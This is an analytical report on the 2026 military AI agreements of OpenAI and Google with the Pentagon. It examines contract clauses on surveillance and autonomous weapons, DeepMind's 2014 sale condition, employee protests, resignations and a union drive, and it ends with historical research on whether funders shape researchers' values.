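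A spokesperson said at the time that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Fortune (2024) reported that by October the company was pitching its products to the military and national security agencies. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defenses against hostile drones. OpenAI's models would help operators interpret sensor data quickly.

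Shooting down a drone injures nobody and may save lives, but it destroys property, usually with a weapon. OpenAI could argue that its models only informed the operators and that Anduril's equipment did the shooting. Google had defended its work on Maven in a similar way.

In June 2025 OpenAI launched a government program alongside a Pentagon prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. It still insisted that "all use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines", Breaking Defense reported. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Smaller deals followed, including one in October in which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to a year of training on AI platforms, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*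 (2025). That was more than the Pentagon had committed when it signed the prototype agreement.

OpenAI's usage policy stopped taking precedence in early 2026, when the company negotiated to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that OpenAI allow "all lawful uses", as it had demanded of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI announced on February 9 that it was joining, and argued in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the people defending the country should have the best tools available. Eighteen days after the announcement, it agreed to the classified deal.

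### The clauses of the February agreement

OpenAI negotiated the classified agreement in a few days and published part of it on February 28. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three absolute red lines and quotes the contract clauses meant to protect them, though the clauses themselves are not absolute.

| Red line OpenAI announced | What the February clauses forbid |
|---|---|
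| Mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities |
| Directing autonomous weapons | "Independently" directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems | Making decisions that already require a human's approval under the same authorities |

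The opening clause permits use for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these phrases add almost nothing, because the military decides what its operations require and can write its own protocols. "Well-established" might give OpenAI a weak basis for objecting to a protocol the Pentagon had only just written.

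The weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. No statute forbids autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack, as The Decoder points out.

Suppose an officer sends armed drones into a valley with orders to hit any tank of a certain type, and an OpenAI model chooses the tanks. If senior officials have approved the weapon, department policy does not require anyone to control the individual attacks. The clause would then allow a use that the announced red line forbids.

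OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably reply that the Department of Defense also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, which could be called human control. But on this reading the clause forbids only weapons that already violate department policy. It still has some value, because a violation would also breach the contract and OpenAI could end the agreement.

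The contract also repeats the directive's requirement to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The directive exempts "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not require this testing for a model that chose and attacked computer networks.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness as the one on weapons. A military office could let a model decide which employees to investigate as security risks if no existing rule required a person to approve the decision. Another clause bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act restricts the military's role in policing, so this clause also prohibits only what the law already prohibits.

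### Bought data and the March amendment

The February clauses on surveillance covered only "private information". They required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and several other authorities. But they did not mention data that agencies can lawfully buy from brokers, which had been one of Amodei's main worries.

OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, seems to have misunderstood this point. When someone asked on X whether the Pentagon could analyze commercial data at scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

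After several days of criticism, OpenAI announced new contract language on March 2, under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". According to a second sentence, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cites sources who said the two sides had agreed on the text but not formally signed it.

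The amendment goes further than the law, at least on a natural reading, since buying a database to track Americans is legal but would now breach the contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, is less sure. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she notes that the ban begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the limit. The Pentagon could then argue that a lawful search is not the kind of surveillance the contract forbids.

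She also warns that the word "intentionally" may leave the prohibition with little effect. Officers who searched the phone locations of everyone near a suspected foreign agent could say they were intentionally tracking only the agent, even if the search also covered thousands of Americans. A definition of domestic surveillance that included such foreseeable results would fix this, but OpenAI has not published one.

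Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on Americans from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But the published text does leave "surveillance" undefined.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models under this agreement. Carson did not believe the contract contained this exclusion, because it would keep the models from agencies whose analysis the military needed for the war with Iran. OpenAI has not published the wording. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so the company seems to regard the exclusion as temporary.

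### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if it later loosened its policies. Mulligan confirmed on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not hold the Pentagon to the rules as they stood then.

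Howard and Versweyveld rely partly on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave an injured couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court ruled that the railroad no longer had to honor the couple's. In a 1996 case, regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing rivals, and Congress then abolished that treatment. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that contracts with the government remain subject to later changes in the law.

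These cases support their argument less than they suggest, because both concern new laws that forbade what a contract had promised. OpenAI is worried about a new policy that permits more, and a customer can normally promise to follow an older, stricter rule without breaking any law. In the 1996 case, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promise, so the savings banks still benefited from their contracts.

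Howard and Versweyveld are more convincing about the text. The weapons clause has no date. Only the sentence on testing has one, and it describes what the 2023 directive requires, with no clear promise to keep following that version. Lawyers can tie an agreement to the law as it stood on a certain date by adding a "freezing clause", which is common in international investment agreements. OpenAI published no such clause, and the procurement experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall seeing one in a government contract.

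This matters because in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. But even a clause that perfectly froze the 2023 directive would do little to strengthen the limit on weapons, since that directive already allows autonomous weapons.

### Whether the cloud rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, such as the drone itself. This is partly right. A drone that must contact a server before each attack is of little use when the enemy jams its signal, and the largest models are too big to fit aboard.

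But many drones have a working connection, and pilots have flown armed ones from other continents for years. A drone could send its video to a server and receive a target in return, with no person involved. That would be cloud deployment, and The Decoder notes that a connection to a server does not amount to human control. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the work that leads to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, already happens in the cloud.

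Cloud deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule them out. It is more useful for letting OpenAI monitor its models and keep control of them, which the company could not do with a copy running on a drone.

### The case for the safety stack

Mulligan argued that critics were paying too much attention to the contract. She said the Pentagon's position was that OpenAI could build its models however it liked and choose what they refused, but should not "try to govern our operational decisions through usage policies". She wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

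OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, can run and update classifiers, and will involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. In the example of the tanks, a classifier, unlike a usage policy, might detect that the model was choosing targets from a video stream and block its answers before a drone fired.

Tillipman thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a violation as it happens. In a longer paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests the stack could even restrict the Pentagon more than the contractual limits Anthropic wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused.

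OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. Mowshowitz disputes this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. But the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit gave OpenAI's claim some support, since Anthropic could not see what Claude Gov's monitor recorded. If OpenAI's stack works as described, the company has more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude.

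The main weakness is that none of the published clauses gives OpenAI the right to block a lawful use. Tillipman asks what happens if the safety stack stops something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would answer, since it calls for models without vendor limits on lawful military uses. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

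A safeguard that the customer merely tolerates may last only as long as OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives. The White House memorandum of June 2026 weakened it further, because updating a classifier to refuse more requests could count as blocking a military system or changing it without approval. The memorandum may not override an existing agreement, but it gives Pentagon negotiators a reason to demand changes.

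The cleared engineers are also a less certain safeguard than they sound. According to The Intercept, a contract document dated February 27 describes them as helping the military set up and use the system, and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer there might notice a forbidden use, but reporting the officers responsible would take some courage, because the engineer's job is to make the system work for them.

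### Secrecy and the backlash

Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can check how the published clauses fit with the rest of the contract. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract could clarify the agreement. He thought OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the agreement differently than the Pentagon does.

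The missing pages would also show what OpenAI can do about a breach. The company says it could terminate the contract. But the deal appears to amend the 2025 prototype agreement, which was an "other transaction", and Tillipman explains that the usual law on government contract disputes does not cover such agreements. If so, OpenAI would have only the remedies it negotiated.

Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 had signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter supporting Anthropic. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the published language was "all lawful use" followed mostly by "window dressing". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7, five days after the amendment. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation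 than they got".

The uninstall rate for ChatGPT's mobile app rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after the announcement, Glover reports, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a time. The uninstall figure does not show how many of these users stayed away. Altman conceded that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Within days, the protest led to the March amendment, which banned tracking Americans through purchased data. The Maven protest at Google took about three months, but it won a promise that the contract would lapse, while OpenAI kept its deal with better wording. The amendment also did not change the weapons clause, although autonomous weapons were half of the original dispute.

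### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, a version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, obtained through a public records lawsuit, raised new doubts about the safety stack. It listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document showed that both sides had signed a version with the same number on February 6.

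OpenAI said it had never agreed to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon said the wording was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document made OpenAI's denial harder to assess. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A clerical mistake is plausible in a release of more than 400 pages, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed contract could disprove it.

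A low refusal rate is not bad in itself, and Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The document does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

Even if the document was only a draft, it is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's defense of the deal. She wrote in March that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", but OpenAI says the department had asked for models that rarely refuse and that the company turned the request down. She may have meant only the talks over classified networks. The version signed on February 27 still has a section on testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all of its text.

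## DeepMind's condition of sale and Google's classified agreement

In April 2026, two months after OpenAI's deal, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, grew partly out of a London startup whose founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. By 2026 that condition had no visible effect on what Google sold.

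### The terms of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with private money, some of it from Peter Thiel's venture fund. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders had unusual bargaining power because few people could do what their researchers did and Facebook was reportedly also interested in buying it.

Hassabis has said publicly that the terms of the sale barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google also promised to set up an ethics board. When an interviewer said in 2025 that Hassabis had signed a contract ruling out military use, he did not dispute it. This is good evidence that the two sides reached some agreement, but neither has published it, so outsiders do not know its wording, whether it had an end date, or what the founders could do if Google broke it.

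The wording could determine whether the condition covered military uses of DeepMind's published research. Suppose DeepMind's researchers had published a better way of recognizing objects in video, and a Google Cloud team had used it in a product for the air force. A clause covering only DeepMind's own systems would have allowed this, while one covering anything derived from its research would have forbidden it. The broader clause would have been very hard to enforce, though, because any defense contractor could have read the same paper.

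Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board or when it met. A secret board can still advise executives, but employees can't take a complaint to people they can't identify, and nobody outside will notice if the board stops meeting.

### From a separate lab to the center of Google

The founders spent years seeking a stronger guarantee, a legal structure that would put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but the talks with Google failed in 2021. Hassabis later told the writer of a book about DeepMind that he had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", without depending on anyone's good intentions. He had come to think that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and he decided to build trust and influence inside Google instead.

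He has a point about boards, which often give way under pressure. But an executive faces the same pressure, reports to the person applying it, and usually owns a lot of the company's stock. After 2021, the 2014 condition depended largely on whether Hassabis still believed in it.

In July 2018, while the talks were going on, DeepMind and its three founders signed the same public Future of Life Institute pledge as Elon Musk, promising not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons or support their use. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, also signed. The pledge did not cover other military work, and breaking it risked only embarrassment. But employees could quote it to its signers, which they could not do with the secret sale agreement.

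In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. People from both groups built Gemini, and nobody could separate DeepMind's contribution from the rest. A bar on military use of "DeepMind's technology" therefore had to cover either Gemini, Google's main AI product, or almost nothing. Google later sold Gemini to the Pentagon, which suggests it did not consider itself bound by the broader reading.

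In a May 2024 letter, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked the company to investigate whether militaries were using its technology through Google's cloud, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent future military use. They based their case mostly on Google's published AI Principles. That was probably their best option, but Google removed the relevant part nine months later, in a change that Hassabis helped announce.

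Hassabis defended the change in the 2025 interview by saying that the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always asked whether the benefits of a project substantially outweighed the risks. In the old list, that test applied only to technologies likely to cause overall harm. The bans on weapons and on surveillance that violated accepted norms had no such exception.

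Hassabis's change of mind probably mattered more to the 2014 condition of sale than any legal argument, because only the people who had sold DeepMind could have enforced it. Suleyman had left Google by 2022, and Hassabis now ran the lab whose models Google was selling.

### What Google agreed to

Google signed the classified agreement on April 27, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google said it had amended its existing contract. A company spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

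Neither side published the terms, which are known mainly from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. It reported that the Pentagon could use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that this phrase came from a single anonymous source. But a source also confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios, and the Pentagon's May 1 announcement used similar words for all eight suppliers. The broad permission is therefore fairly certain, while the other reported terms have less support.

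The two sides reportedly agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must help adjust the system's safety settings and filters at the government's request. Under another clause, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

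| Subject | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | The models "shall not be intentionally used" for it | The system "should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The models may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The system "should not be used" for them, including for selecting targets, without appropriate human oversight |
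| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that Google's wording has no legal force. "Should not" expresses only a preference, and the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. In an interview with Nolan, Bullock said OpenAI seemed to have obtained at least some contractual guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, while Google had not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and could have weakened its guarantee elsewhere.

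The two companies' limits on weapons differ less. OpenAI's clause is binding, but it forbids only what law or policy already forbids. Google's wording covers more, because it mentions target selection and does not depend on existing rules, but it does not bind the Pentagon. Even if it did, "appropriate human oversight" would not necessarily require a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire, according to Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, who spoke to The Information. The oversight phrase may also apply to surveillance. If so, the parties did not express even a preference against supervised mass surveillance.

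The clause on filters makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose an intelligence office asks Gemini to go through a million Americans' messages and list those who seem hostile to the president. The Pentagon's lawyers approve, but Gemini refuses. If the reported terms are accurate, Google has to help adjust the filter when the office asks. With OpenAI's models, the office would have to persuade the company or threaten to take its business elsewhere. That might well work, but OpenAI could refuse without breaching any term it has published.

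Google has also stressed that it provides "API access", which means the customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. On the public internet, those requests normally go to the provider's computers, where the provider can check them for misuse. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that this picture is misleading for a classified network, where the servers are probably in the military's own facilities with no connection to Google. He was guessing about the arrangement, but it would resemble Anthropic's, under which Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude.

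### Google's defense and the drone contest

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This consensus was fairly weak, since the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on binding terms on both subjects.

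The better argument for the deal was that refusing would have hurt Google badly and changed little. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the military, and Google had seen what happened to Anthropic. Nolan reports that Google could point to "significant legal and business risks" of rejecting the Pentagon's language. Turner, who opposed the deal, also thought the government's antitrust cases against Google left the company exposed to pressure.

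Google had turned down other military work that winter. On February 11, it told the government that it was dropping out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

If the review was the real reason, Google still had a working limit on military projects a year after it deleted its list of forbidden applications. Reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. They have much less to judge under the classified agreement, because an officer can later connect Gemini to a drone swarm without submitting a proposal to Google, and the company may never learn about it. Google's ethics review can therefore reject a weapons project while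 its general contract allows the military to build something similar with the same model.

### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the agreement. The account of private conversations below is his own. In February, after federal officers shot and killed people in Minneapolis, he began by urging Google to stop selling to US immigration agencies. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic then turned his attention to the Pentagon.

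He did not think a large petition would work, because Google's executives were used to handling petitions. He thought the company could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a handful of famous ones. Dean was the obvious person to approach. He had joined Google when it had about 30 employees, he helped lead the Gemini project and he had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons.

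In late February about 250 employees signed Turner's petition to Dean. It asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the New York Times reported. In March Dean signed the court brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic. Turner says he encouraged Dean to sign it.

The brief affected Pentagon officials, though perhaps not as its signers wanted. According to the New York Times, some officials already distrusted Google because it had left Maven, and the signatures reminded them that it might back out again. This may have delayed the deal and weakened Google's bargaining position, since the company had to convince officials that it would stay.

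Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal that proposed two contractual limits. The first would require people to control each use of force against a target, except in defenses against incoming munitions. The second would let the government use Google's models to study specific people it was already investigating, but not to turn bulk data into profiles of everyone else. A neutral auditor would check that the government complied. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the customer's plans were lawful.

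A panel of seven senior Google employees would advise the chief scientist on military contracts. The panel could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. The proposal addresses some of the gaps in OpenAI's terms, because its limit on weapons would apply even where no law or policy requires human control.

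The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected these terms, since Hegseth had ordered every AI contract to include "any lawful use" language. Turner accepts this and thinks Google should then have turned down the agreement. The proposal was probably more useful as a demand Dean or Hassabis could make of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a condition of staying at the company.

Neither of them is known to have done so. Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead the review panel. Turner says Dean did not take up the idea, and does not disclose the rest of the conversation. On April 1 Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to their subordinates, and he never heard a verdict. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

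He learned of the agreement late at night from a group chat. He posted that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and he later left the company without another job. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible, but Dean could also have pushed hard in private for stronger terms and failed to get them.

Turner also thinks that Dean, Hassabis and the other signers of the 2018 pledge should explain how they can stay at Google, say they no longer hold to the pledge, or leave. They could answer that a general-purpose model is not a weapon and that nobody has shown the military put Gemini in one. But they also promised not to "support" the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google has given up the means to check whether it is doing so.

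### Why 600 signatures failed

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published an open letter to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses, because its staff would not see what the military did. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, compared with the nearly 4,000 that led Google to end its part in Maven in 2018.

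Alphabet's workforce has more than doubled since the Maven petition, so the share of employees who signed fell more sharply than the number, from almost 5 percent for the petition to well under 1 percent for the new letter. Secrecy explains some of the drop. Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating or had signed, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the letter.

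Organizing had also become harder since 2018, but it was still possible. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's employees could evidently still collect as many signatures as in 2018 when their own jobs were at stake, at least with more time and help from unions.

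More signatures might not have changed the result. The Maven protesters had about three months to persuade Google not to renew a small contract. The 2026 letter came out at most hours before Google signed. Its signers were also asking for much more, since the Pentagon was a major cloud customer and any supplier that refused its terms risked the same treatment as Anthropic. To make Pichai reconsider, employees would have had to threaten something he feared more than retaliation from Hegseth, such as the departure of the people who build Gemini.

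### The October resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, resigned over the deal in the spring, and two DeepMind researchers followed in October.

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. The day after news of the Pentagon deal came out, she stopped working, using sick leave and vacation, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also objected to Google's contracts with Israel. Liguori told Biddle that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She had come to see her work on the power grid as making the company look good, and called it "building the nice face of the devil", according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

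Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, had resigned earlier that month. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, he thought Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its models. Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts consistently, that its AI Principles are part of that review, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns.

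Liguori's employment contract forbade her to disparage DeepMind for the rest of her life, and she broke it by speaking publicly. She says no other leading AI lab imposes this restriction. After she publicized the clause, the company began looking at how to amend it in existing contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

This concession was small compared with the Pentagon contract, but it could matter for later promises. When a company makes commitments about secret work, its former employees are among the few people who can warn the public if it breaks them. A lifelong ban on criticism would have kept many of them quiet.

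### The London union drive

DeepMind's London staff have tried to gain more lasting influence by unionizing. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. On May 5, 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal became public, two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, were asking Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 employees.

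UK-based Google DeepMind workers want Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The first two requests would bring back roughly what DeepMind's founders asked for in 2014, but employees would negotiate the terms and could keep them even if the founders changed their minds.

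The Communication Workers Union said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. Only union members voted, so the figure is little evidence of support across the office. Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

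A union official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Google would have to respect the result. On December 1 Steinhorn reported that employees expected to vote soon, but no date had been announced.

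Even a clear victory might not give the unions a say over military contracts. Google described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), and its managers now argue that the law limits negotiations to such matters. Their case is fairly strong, because a British employer forced by the committee to recognize a union normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to discuss more.

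The unions would then have to persuade Google to go further. A right to refuse particular projects may be the easiest demand to win, because it resembles an ordinary working condition and would not require Google to cancel anything. It would let a researcher avoid building a targeting system, but it would do little for someone who improves Gemini in general, since the Pentagon gets those improvements too. For the larger demands, the employees' best hope is that Google fears losing them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries a lot about people leaving.

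## Research on whether funders shape the values of those they fund

Historians and social scientists were studying how money influences researchers long before the Pentagon bought AI chatbots. Most of their evidence concerns physicists, banks, professors and ordinary engineers, and very little is about the executives who sign AI contracts. The evidence is fairly good that funders affect what people work on, but much weaker that they affect what people refuse to do.

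### Cold War physics

The best-known dispute is about American physics after the Second World War. US spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war, according to a lecture by the MIT historian David Kaiser (2020). In 1949, 96% of the money for such research at universities came from defense-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but by 1954 the defense share had risen to 98%.

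Kaiser took these figures from the historian Paul Forman, who argued in 1987 that military money had redirected the field. In Forman's view, physicists believed they were following their curiosity while they drifted from fundamental questions toward devices the military could use.

In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles replied that physicists had kept their own aims. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but described a field that flourished and diversified. Particle physics grew along with subjects directly tied to national security, such as microelectronics. Physicists also gained influence over their patrons, and from 1951 a science advisory committee gave them access to the White House.

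Since the two historians agree about who paid, the funding figures can't settle their disagreement. Forman's case would be stronger if physicists had dropped promising problems that did not interest the military, or if physicists in countries with little military funding had chosen different problems. Kevles's would be stronger if physicists had planned their research before the money arrived and then carried it out unchanged.

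The evidence is mixed. Half of the research money from the Office of Naval Research went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the giant particle accelerators, which had little direct military use. But Benjamin Wilson, whose research Physics Today also describes, traced the whole field of nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

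*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tests Forman's view that devices crowded out deeper questions against the work of one quantum optics physicist, Marlan Scully. Scully worked on military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and each kind of work helped the other. This weakens Forman's claim but can't rule it out, because Scully might have done even more fundamental work without the devices, and nobody can observe American physics without the Cold War.

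The dispute leaves out a distinction that matters for AI companies, between choosing what to research and controlling how the results are used. Physicists could keep their scientific aims and still help build weapons, and Kevles himself notes that they helped speed up the missile program. An AI lab could likewise choose all its own research problems and let the Pentagon use the results however it liked.

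In the 1980s, many physicists opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and some refused to work on it. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military* (Hamblin, 2016) reports the historian Sarah Bridger's explanation that these scientists had justified their weapons research as deterrence, which kept the Cold War from becoming open war, and that a shield that made nuclear war seem survivable undermined this justification. Decades of military funding had not made them willing to build anything the government asked for, although they had built a great deal under the same justification.

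### Organizational imprinting

Management scholars' theory of imprinting could explain why a company might resemble its first funder long after the money is gone. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in the same period tend to share features and keep them for decades. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik developed this into a broader theory in 2013, arguing that an organization is unusually open to outside influence during short sensitive periods, when it takes on features of its surroundings that last even after those surroundings change.

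Founding is the most obvious sensitive period. In *Theorizing Historical Processes*, Marquis (2019) also lists going public and changing the main business, and writes that imprints can last for hundreds of years. The sale of a company seems to qualify too, since new owners can replace managers and rewrite rules. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis applies the theory to American banks and suggests that those founded where conditions encouraged branches to coordinate learned a skill that later made them more likely to buy other banks.

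Suppose a robotics lab spends its first ten years on Army contracts. It hires engineers who are comfortable with soldiers, learns the Army's purchasing rules and trains new employees in its habits. The theory predicts that Army work will still seem normal there when most of its customers are warehouses. It also predicts that staff at a lab built on civilian money will find their first military contract strange and make more rules about it. In both labs, policy on military work should change mostly around a sale, a stock listing or a new line of business, and much less when a large contract arrives.

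A later influence may not completely replace an earlier one. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips followed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. They describe its imprints as "sedimented", meaning laid down in layers. A lab that changed owners might therefore keep some of its old habits under the new rules.

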